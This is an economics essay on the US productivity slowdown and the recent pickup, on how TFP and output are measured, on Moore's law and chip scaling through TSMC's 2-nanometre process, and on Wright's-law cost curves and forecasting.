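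The second slowdown began before the financial crisis. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, dates the break in labour productivity to the end of 2003. He also found that the housing and finance bubble had not distorted the figures, because the slowdown was in the three-quarters of the economy outside those sectors, mainly in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. The slowdown did not differ much between states where house prices soared and crashed and other states.

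Fernald concludes that computers and the internet gave growth a one-time boost that lasted nearly a decade, after which it returned to its 1973–95 pace. On this view, anyone who compares today's growth with that of 1997–2005 is comparing it with an unusually good period.

### The pickup since 2022

Output per hour has grown faster again since about 2022. It rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. TFP has grown more slowly, by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025.

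Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, splits the pickup into its sources. These figures, from the San Francisco Fed, adjust TFP for how hard firms are using their workers and machines:

| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Adjusted TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–22 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has recovered more than half of its post-2004 decline, while growth in adjusted TFP has recovered hardly any. Li attributes much of the recent strength to investment and more intensive use of existing capacity, which together added 1.3 points a year, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22.

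The timing makes AI less likely to be the original cause of the acceleration. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small and coincided with a burst of new businesses and job-changing during the pandemic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), also find that the acceleration mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

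Comparisons across industries give only weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Syverson finds that productivity growth accelerated more in sectors that use AI more, but the correlation could be due to chance. It more than doubles when he excludes retail, which accelerated a lot while using little AI, though he admits that excluding it is "thin statistical ice". Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022 and that AI adoption explains little of the shift. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that output per hour in that sector has risen much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But the sector employs few people, so even a large gain there has little effect on the national figure.

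Part of the pickup could also be a counting error. Employers often leave unauthorised immigrants out of the state insurance reports that the government uses to correct its job counts, as the Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains. If the official figures miss these workers, they understate hours worked and overstate output per hour.

It will take years to know whether the trend has changed. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between a fast and a slow state. At the end of 2025, the model put the probability of the fast state at 57% using output per hour and 21% using TFP. The signals were similarly mixed when the data were cut off at 1997, early in the last productivity boom. That is a reason not to dismiss the pickup, but it is only one precedent,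 and output per hour grows faster than TFP in any investment boom, including those that don't lead to lasting productivity gains.

Forecasters have been slow to recognize a productivity slowdown before. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, notes that annual growth in output per hour has ranged from −2% to 7%, averaging just over 2%. The White House's economic advisers did not sharply cut their estimate of trend growth until 1979, years after the slowdown had begun.

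### What else is in the residual

TFP is the part of output that measured inputs don't account for, and it reflects more than technology. The most obvious other factor is idle capacity. During the recession of 2007–09, TFP fell by about 5% relative to its trend and then recovered quickly, though firms had not lost any technical knowledge. It fell because firms had less work for factories and staff that still counted as inputs.

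Fernald corrects for this with hours per worker. When orders rise, firms tend to ask their existing staff to work longer before they hire, so he treats longer hours as a sign that people are also working harder and machines are running for more of the day. The correction can turn a rise in TFP into a fall. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, which publishes his series, TFP rose by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. It fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the last two quarters. American technology surely did not get worse that fast, so a single year of this series is a poor measure of innovation.

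TFP also changes when resources move between firms. Suppose two firms use the same machines and each employs 50 hours of labour, but one produces $40 of goods an hour and the other $60. Total output is $5,000. If ten hours of labour, with their machines, move to the more productive firm, output rises to $5,200, so TFP rises 4% without any new invention. The reverse can happen when good firms stop expanding. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, this is one reason why economists who divide productivity growth by research effort disagree with Teresa Fort and colleagues, who attribute weak growth to trends common to all firms.

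New technology can even lower measured productivity at first. A company that pays staff to redesign its work around AI is investing, but accountants record the wages as a cost and don't count the redesign as output. When the redesign helps to produce goods years later, the extra output is counted as TFP growth because nobody recorded the redesign as capital. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call this the productivity J-curve. For earlier technologies, they found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade and that the cumulative measurement error could exceed 10%.

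Inventions therefore show up late in TFP. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt their plants around them, decades after the first power stations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not affect TFP in 2026, and might never do so. TFP also misses some benefits of research altogether. The Bureau's output figures exclude government, nonprofit institutions and households, which leaves out most universities and many hospitals. Longer lives add to TFP only if they lead to more sales per unit of input.

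### Is the slowdown a measurement error?

Statisticians can also mismeasure output. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's and is twice as good, they have to decide how much of the improvement to count as extra output. Free services are even harder to measure. Wikipedia adds almost nothing to GDP, although far more people use it than used the printed encyclopaedias whose sales were counted.

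Such errors exist, but they can explain a slowdown only if they have grown. If statisticians miss half a point of growth every year, true growth is always half a point higher than measured growth, and it falls by just as much between periods.

In 2017 Syverson tested whether measurement errors could have grown enough after 2004 to explain the productivity slowdown. By 2015 annual output in the United States was at least $2.7 trillion lower than it would have been without the slowdown, or about $8,400 per person. Published estimates of what people gain from free internet services fell far short of that. For computing and communications to account for the missing output, those industries would have to have grown several times as fast as the statistics show. The slowdown also appeared in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that made or used more digital technology.

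He also checked whether firms were paying people to build things that the firms then gave away. If so, national income should exceed national output, and since 2004 it has, on average. But the gap opened before the slowdown began, and it came from unusually high profits and other capital income, not from wages.

Correcting the official prices of computers and software raises growth in every period, but more in 1995–2004, when the United States still made more of its own hardware, so the slowdown after 2004 becomes slightly worse. Free apps also explain little of the slowdown, because people mostly use them in their leisure time, which productivity figures have never covered. Mismeasurement is thus a poor explanation for the slowdown. Comparisons over a century are much less certain, because nobody knows whether the statistics left out more of the value of antibiotics and refrigerators than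 they now leave out of the value of smartphones.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

All of these growth rates are percentages, but the model that Jones, López-Salido and Philippon prefer for American TFP has it rising by a constant amount each year. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) had already found no evidence in any country that the yearly gain gets bigger as TFP rises. The data go back to 1600 for Britain and 1890 for the United States, according to NYU Stern. The size of the gain increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so American growth since the 1930s has not slowed in this sense. An earlier version of the paper (Philippon 2022) did find a slowdown in the euro area since the late 1990s.

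Living standards would still rise by a larger amount each year, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to build more capital, which raises output further. But their growth rate would drift towards zero.

Critics reply that an exponential curve does better over the long run if both models get equal treatment, and that the straight line does better on recent data because of how the tests handle random noise. A line that steepens in 1650, 1830 and 1930 also looks much like an exponential curve approximated by straight segments.

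The official American figures fit the straight line only loosely. With TFP set at 100 in 1948, the growth rates in the first table imply these gains:

| Period | Growth rate, % a year | Gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2019–25 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The slowdowns after 1973 and 2005 appear in both the percentage and point columns. But growth since 2019 has been well below that of 1948–60 in percentage terms and slightly above it in points. The index is now about 228, so returning to the 2% growth of the 1960s would take more than 4.5 points a year, a rate the United States has not reached in any of these periods.

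## Moore's law

Fernald credits computers and the internet with the American productivity boom that ended around 2004. Both depended on a steady fall in the cost of the transistor, the tiny electrical switch used to build computer chips. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the usual name for this progress. People who doubt that technology is slowing tend to cite it, while others declare it over every few years, and the two groups often look at different data.

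### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), a magazine article, he started from the cost of making a chip. If a maker puts more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on a piece of silicon, each one accounts for a smaller share of the cost of the silicon and its packaging. But more components also make it more likely that one is faulty and the whole chip is scrap. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components.

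Moore's original law was about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, not about the largest or fastest possible chip. In 1965 that number was 50. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number had roughly doubled every year, and another ten years at that pace would take it to 65,000 in 1975.

Moore based his forecast on a line drawn through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In a 2005 interview with Intel, he called the forecast a lucky guess and said that the number of components on a chip had doubled nine times in the decade instead of the predicted ten.

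Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources. Annual doubling since 1959 implied an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly wasting less space between components. By 1975 there was little space left to save, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that doubling would take two years by the end of the decade.

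Moore's 1975 graphs also changed what was measured, from the chip size with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chips on sale. Most later versions of the law use the 1975 measure. Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months himself. He attributed it to Dave House, an Intel colleague who combined the two-year doubling with the increasing speed of transistors.

### How transistors shrank

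Chip makers use light to project a pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer, then etch it and repeat the process with other masks. Each new generation of equipment, or "node", cut the smallest feature they could print by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a transistor then took up half the area. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains what this did to costs with a simple identity:

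cost per transistor = cost of processing a given area of silicon × area per transistor

If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant and the area of a transistor halves every three years, as it did until the mid-1990s, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year. If the area halves every two years, the cost falls by 29%. Processing costs rose with each node, but the industry periodically moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost over more chips. The last such move was to 300-millimetre wafers, around 2002. The industry planned 450-millimetre wafers for about 2012 but never introduced them.

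Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In the 1970s Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out why. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed, which is the number of cycles a chip runs through per second. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by 30%, the clock can run about 40% faster and the chip gets no hotter. This is Dennard scaling, and it appears in the first column of this table. The other columns show what happens if the voltage stays where it is:

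| Multiple from one node to the next | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

By the early 2000s voltages could not fall much further, because a transistor designed for a very low voltage leaks current even when it is switched off. If clock speeds had kept rising as before, heat per square millimetre would have doubled with every node. Flamm dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2003–4. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second, and its fastest of 2024 reaches 6.2 billion in short bursts, a gain that had previously taken a couple of years.

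Makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This works well if a program can split its work between them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, 16 cores make the program only 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Heat also remained a problem because, as the last column shows, a chip gets hotter with each node even at a constant clock speed. Part of the chip therefore has to sit idle or run slowly. Flamm cites a projection that up to half of a chip would be "dark" in this way by 2018.

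### Six series

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on the series. These are approximate yearly gains:

| What is measured | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 49% (1971–2005) | 29% (2005–24) |
| Transistors per square millimetre, Apple phone processors | 50% (2016–20) | 11% (2020–23) |
| Transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost, Intel | 43% (2004–06) | 22% (2010–12) |
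| Speed of one core, Intel desktop processors | 58% (1995–2000) | 17% (2005–16) |
| Computation per joule, Nvidia data-centre chips | 82% (2016–20) | 31% (2020–24) |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips | 41% (2007–25) | 49% (2023–25) |

The two figures in the last row come from different studies that overlap in time, so they don't show an acceleration.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024. The number doubled every 2.0 years on average over that period, so people can still say that Moore's law holds. But the doubling time is 2.7 years when measured from a chip with 1.7 billion transistors that Moore mentioned in a 2005 interview. Blackwell also combines two pieces of silicon in one package, and counting transistors per piece raises the doubling time since 2005 to 3.2 years.

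**Transistors per square millimetre.** Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area is a better measure of density than the node name, which stopped matching any physical dimension of the transistor long ago. Apple's phone processors make a convenient series, since they do similar work every year and Apple usually moves to a new process early. Their density was 26 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016, 134 million in 2020 and 183 million in 2023. Between 2020 and 2023, the name of the process went from "5 nanometre" to "3 nanometre". If those were real lengths, density would have risen by a factor of 2.8, but it rose by a factor of 1.37. These densities can't be compared with those of other kinds of chip. Nvidia's H100, made with a variant of the same 5-nanometre technology as Apple's 2020 chip, has only 98 million transistors per square millimetre.

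**Cost per transistor.** This is the closest series to Moore's original claim, and the hardest to get. Intel showed its investors one version in 2012 and a very different one in 2015. Flamm read the figures off the two graphs and calculated how fast the cost fell each year up to each node:

| Node and year of first chip | Intel's 2012 version | Intel's 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, 2004 | 32% | 12% |
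| 65 nm, 2006 | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nm, 2007 | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm, 2010 | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm, 2012 | 18% | 13% |
| 14 nm, 2014 | – | 19% |

The 2012 version shows a marked slowdown, and the 2015 version shows a slower past followed by a speed-up. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the transistor density of its actual chips to a theoretical density that ignores the space wiring takes up in real designs. Intel also forecast a fall of 21% a year to its next node, which it expected in 2017. The node arrived in late 2019, and the delay alone reduces the forecast fall to about 10% a year.

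Other companies were less optimistic. A Samsung marketing director said that transistors cost more at 14 nanometres than before, and the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained that costs were no longer falling as they used to. Flamm attributes the difference to scale. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. At $10 million, masks add $2,000 to the cost of each wafer if the customer orders 5,000 of them, and $20 if it orders 500,000. Intel sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, so it could probably still cut its costs at a node where smaller customers could not. Flamm knows of no figures from Intel since September 2017 showing that its costs were still falling.

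**The speed of one core.** Flamm used a standard set of test programs that run one task at a time. Speed grew 17% a year in the later period, doubling about every four and a half years instead of every year and a half as in the late 1990s. On tests heavy in arithmetic with fractional numbers, annual growth fell from 64% to about 25%. The full slowdown affected any software that cannot split its work between cores.

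**Computation per joule.** According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), the energy Nvidia's chips need for a trillion operations on 16-bit numbers, the short format common in AI, fell from 14.14 joules in 2016 to 1.28 in 2020 and 0.44 in 2024. Much of the first drop came from a one-time design change in 2017, when Nvidia added special units for multiplying blocks of numbers. The study's fitted trend is a 31% fall in energy each year, which means 45% more computation per joule. This is close to the 40% a year in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). All of these figures are based on each chip's rated power and peak speed, which real programs rarely match.

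### Why AI chips improved faster than transistors

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, including Flamm, studied 102 of Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs, released from 2007 to 2025, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). GPUs perform thousands of simple operations at once, which suits AI. Their speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.4 years. Release prices grew by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, as shown in the table. Nvidia doesn't publish official prices for these chips, and the team had to leave about a third of them out of this calculation.

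Designers achieved some of this by giving up other kinds of performance. Many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, and speed on those grew by only 20% to 40% a year, depending on the type of chip. That speed peaked in Nvidia's top chips in 2022 and has since fallen, because AI has little use for such precision and space on the chip is valuable. The newest chip may therefore be worse for climate modelling than the one before it. The speed at which a GPU can fetch data from its memory also grew slowly, doubling only every 3.4 years, so the processing units in the fastest chips increasingly wait for data.

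Nvidia's own version of the trend, "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, is a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024. The starting chip's speed is for 16-bit numbers, while the final chip's is for 4-bit numbers and includes a further doubling for data that contain many zeros. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, so shorter numbers and zeros account for a factor of about eight. The remaining factor of about 130 is a real and very large gain in hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that number formats cannot keep shrinking like this.

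Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers. It then divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This gives the 49% a year for 2023–25, with a margin of error from 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI was still publishing that rate in November 2026. Within that period, performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rate was also roughly 49% a year over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, which costs about 5.5 times as much and is about 200 times as powerful.

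This series uses prices, not manufacturing costs. Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin, while Epoch counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. If Nvidia cut its margins under pressure from competitors, performance per dollar would jump with no improvement in technology.

### What the price indexes show

Chip prices also feed into the productivity statistics, so errors in them contribute to the mismeasurement of output that Syverson examined. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s and by 3% a year between 2011 and 2015, after which the government stopped publishing it.

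Flamm tested this with Intel's list prices from 1996 to 2014. Comparing only models on sale in two consecutive months misses improvements that arrive with new models, so Flamm also estimated how much each feature, such as clock speed, number of cores or memory, adds to the price, and measured how the price of the same bundle of features changed. That price fell by about 70% a year from 1998 to 2001 and 50% a year until early 2004. It fell quickly again from 2006 to 2009, by 35% a year, when Intel replaced its products in response to competition from AMD, but by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

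Another study found that quality-adjusted prices were still falling as fast as ever. Flamm attributes this to features missing from its calculation. In a simulated market where the true price fell by $10, a calculation based only on the chips' speed showed a fall of $75 because it ignored other features that affect production costs. The simulation shows how such an error could arise, but it doesn't establish that this explains the other study's result. However, the slowdown also appears in memory chips, which are simple enough to compare directly. Prices of computers' main memory fell by about 45% a year between 1974 and 1980 and again in the late 1990s, while Korean export prices for memory were roughly flat from 2011 to 2016.

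### The position in 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the world's advanced AI chips, is expanding production of N2, its first "2-nanometre" process. N2 uses a new type of transistor whose gate (the part that switches the current) wraps all the way around thin sheets of silicon, which reduces leakage. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that customers have sent in four times as many finished designs as they had for the previous generation at the same stage. N2 had brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue by July, according to MADBOXPC's *TSMC acelera el despliegue de su proceso de 2 nm* (2026). The company is aiming for 120,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, 20% more than its earlier target (Le Comptoir du Hardware, *TSMC muscle encore sa producción de puces en 2 nm*, 2026).

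Demand is no evidence of shrinking, however. The clearest physical measure is the area of a memory cell, the group of six transistors that stores one bit in a chip's own fast memory. Every maker builds the same kind of cell, so the area is hard to dress up. These are the areas reported for TSMC's smallest cells:

| Process | Start of volume production | Cell area, square micrometres |
|---|---|---|
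| N7 | 2018 | 0.027 |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 |
| N2 | 2025 | about 0.0175 |

The area of the memory cell fell by 35% in seven years. If it had halved every two years, it would now be about 0.0024 square micrometres. The cell did not shrink between N5 and N3E, and it shrank only slightly at N2. On-chip memory takes up a large part of many processors, so its slow shrinkage limits the density of the whole chip even when the logic circuits shrink faster.

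Chipmakers have responded by using more silicon instead of smaller transistors. Since 2022 AMD has sold processors with an extra memory chip, made on an older and cheaper process, stacked on top. Makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, have been adding layers for a decade. Nvidia's largest chips had reached the maximum size that the printing equipment can expose at once, so Blackwell joins two of them with very fast connections. Building from smaller pieces also reduces waste, because a defect ruins less silicon. Moore had already written in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from separately packaged parts.

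Stacking keeps the number of transistors per package rising, but each layer still has to be manufactured, so it lowers the cost of each transistor much less than shrinking did. It also shifts the difficulty to other parts of production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor), rather than the processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, describes TSMC expanding its packaging and stacking capacity alongside its N2 factories.

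The data-centre boom has also made standard memory more expensive. Makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory, and contract prices for standard memory more than doubled within months from late 2025. Progress measured by memory per dollar therefore appears to have reversed, but the cause was a shortage, not a loss of technical ability. Memory prices rose and fell in cycles long before AI, so a trend fitted over a few years can mostly reflect where in the cycle it starts and ends.

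### A forecast that became a schedule

For much of its history, Moore's law was also a plan. A new generation of chips needs new light sources, chemicals, masks and design software at the same time, from different companies. In the early 1990s the American industry's research consortium, SEMATECH, sponsored a shared roadmap of when each of these should be ready. The roadmap was meant to bring out new generations faster and help American firms compete, and it later became international. New generations then began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Flamm credits the coordination with quickening the pace for more than a decade.

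Moore said in the 2005 interview that the industry had made the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. The law had changed from a record of the past into "a driver of what is going to happen". From 2007 Intel marketed its schedule as "tick-tock", promising a new process one year and a new design the next, and it officially gave this up in its 2016 annual report. The last international roadmap came out, incomplete, in 2012, around the time that Intel and others reportedly withdrew.

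The curve's smoothness is therefore weak evidence that technology has a natural rate of progress. Companies chose a pace and spent whatever it took to keep to it, including paying about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 1990s they chose a faster pace and achieved it. They could afford this because the market for computers kept growing and better computers made the next chips easier to design, and few technologies have had either advantage.

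The target also had limits. It could not keep voltages falling after 2004 or bring Intel's 10-nanometre chips to market on time. The sizes in node names kept falling by about 30% with each generation after the transistors had stopped shrinking at that rate, roughly as Goodhart's law would predict. The years when the industry missed its targets are probably better evidence of how hard the problem was than the decades when it met them. By 2019, high costs had left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel developing the most advanced processes for logic chips.

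## How cost curves are drawn and used to forecast

A cost curve tracks the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of plastic. Moore's law is the best-known example, but researchers have drawn similar curves for solar panels, aluminium, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. Some researchers plot cost against the date and others against the total number of units ever made. The same data can show a technology slowing down on one plot but not on the other.

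### Time or cumulative production

When researchers plot cost against time, they usually fit a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × e^(−*mt*)

Here *m* is the yearly rate of decline. The alternative is Wright's law, or the experience curve. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane falls with the number the factory has already built:

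*c*(*x*) = *c*(1) × *x*^(−*b*)

In this formula *x* is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and *c*(1) is the cost of the first unit. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Wright's learning rate for aeroplanes was about 20%, so 2^(−*b*) is about 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32.

The yearly fall in cost then depends on how fast cumulative production grows. These are the results for a constant learning rate of 20%:

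| Growth in cumulative production, % a year | Years to double | Fall in cost, % a year | Fall in cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1.9 | 11 | 69% |
| 30 | 2.6 | 8 | 57% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 3 | 26% |
| 3 | 23 | 0.9 | 9% |

Solar energy's growth averaged the rate in the top row over about thirty years, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). No product can grow that fast forever, so every successful technology's growth eventually slows to the rates in the lower rows.

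This happens even if factories never cut their output. Suppose an industry has made 100 units and makes 20 more every year. In the first year, cumulative production grows by 20% and cost falls by 5.7%. Ten years later, the industry has made 300 units, so another 20 add less than 7% and cost falls by only 2.1%. The decline slows when cost is plotted against time, but a plot against cumulative production, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line because each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the same percentage.

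### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that if production itself grows exponentially, the two laws are the same. If cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, then *t* equals ln(*x*) ÷ *g* (counting from the first unit), and substituting this into the first formula gives

*c* = *c*(0) × *x*^(−*m*/*g*)

This is Wright's law with *b* = *m* ÷ *g*. In the table's second row, *m* is 0.084 and *g* is 0.262 (both continuous rates), so *b* is 0.32.

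Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked this with data on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the directly measured values of *b* were very close to *m* ÷ *g*. Telling the laws apart would require many technologies whose production did not grow this way, and this collection has too few.

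If solar production suddenly started growing faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on Wright's law.

It may also have the cause backwards, since people buy more of a product when its price falls. The economist William Nordhaus used a simple model to show how this can mislead. Suppose a product's cost falls by 5% a year, and its price with it, for reasons unrelated to its production, such as better materials from another industry. Demand grows by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1% to sales. Production then grows by about 10% a year. Someone who plots cost against cumulative production will find *b* = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, a learning rate of 29%, even though making more units had no effect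 on cost.

Adding a time trend to the regression usually doesn't solve this. Cumulative production adds up many years of output, so its yearly ups and downs mostly cancel out and its logarithm is almost a straight line in time. Because log cumulative production and the time trend are so similar, small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

### American production in the Second World War

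World War II gave researchers an unusual chance to separate the effect of cumulative production on costs from the effect of time. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production, where orders depended mainly on the fighting and hardly at all on price. A War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output also rose steeply, levelled off and fell, so cumulative production followed a time trend much less closely than it does in peacetime.

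Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at about 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour hours needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout, as Wright's law predicts. But the same study cites research on Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, where productivity stopped improving when Boeing scaled down production.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified government handbook. They then ran regressions of cost on cumulative production, with and without a time trend. Converting their coefficients into learning rates gives:

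| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products, early and late in the war | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and the abstract of the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also puts the two in "roughly similar proportions". If the same split applied to a modern product with an apparent learning rate of 20%, *b* would be 0.16 instead of 0.32. A subsidy that led to an extra doubling of production would then cut the product's cost by about 11%, compared with 20% on the simple curve.

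The equal split is a rough average of quite different results. In the labour data the time trend is 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, which is far too fast to be the general progress of the economy. It probably includes wartime factors such as new factories and military research. The contract prices are the weakest of the three sources, because there are only seven series and the effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend.

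The answer also depends on how much experience factories had before the records begin. American firms made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that earlier experience with every model was worth 20% of its wartime output. Factories built 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters in the war, which the researchers treated as if 136 had come before. The first 136 wartime fighters then count as one doubling of experience, but they would be about seven doublings if the count started from the first fighter. Other assumptions the researchers tried often gave time a larger share, but none they found plausible gave it more than about 70%.

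The result may not fully apply in peacetime. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas makers of solar cells and batteries keep changing theirs. Wartime contracts also gave firms little reason to cut costs, since the government could renegotiate their profits afterwards.

### Testing forecasts on the past

A forecaster can use a cost curve without knowing what causes the trend, as long as it continues. Researchers test such forecasts by hindcasting, in which they choose a past year, fit the curve only to earlier data, and compare the forecast with what happened next.

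Nagy and colleagues did this for every possible year in their 62 series, each 10 to 39 years long. They tried six formulas, including one that attributes falling costs purely to economies of scale and so uses the current year's production instead of the cumulative total. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The economies-of-scale formula did worse over short periods, which is some evidence that past production matters too. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

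The differences between the formulas were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so whether a technology is predictable matters more to a forecast than which formula is used. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's cost forecast was too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

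Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treat cost as a random walk with a trend. If a shortage raises the cost this year, an ordinary trend line assumes that the cost will return to the line. A random walk has no line to return to, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and each shock stays in the data. The expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's squared yearly noise, is then

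(*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *τ* is there because shocks accumulate. The *τ*² ÷ *m* is there because the estimated trend is slightly wrong, and that error grows with every year. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of the yearly noise:

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 past changes | Trend from 33 past changes |
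|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

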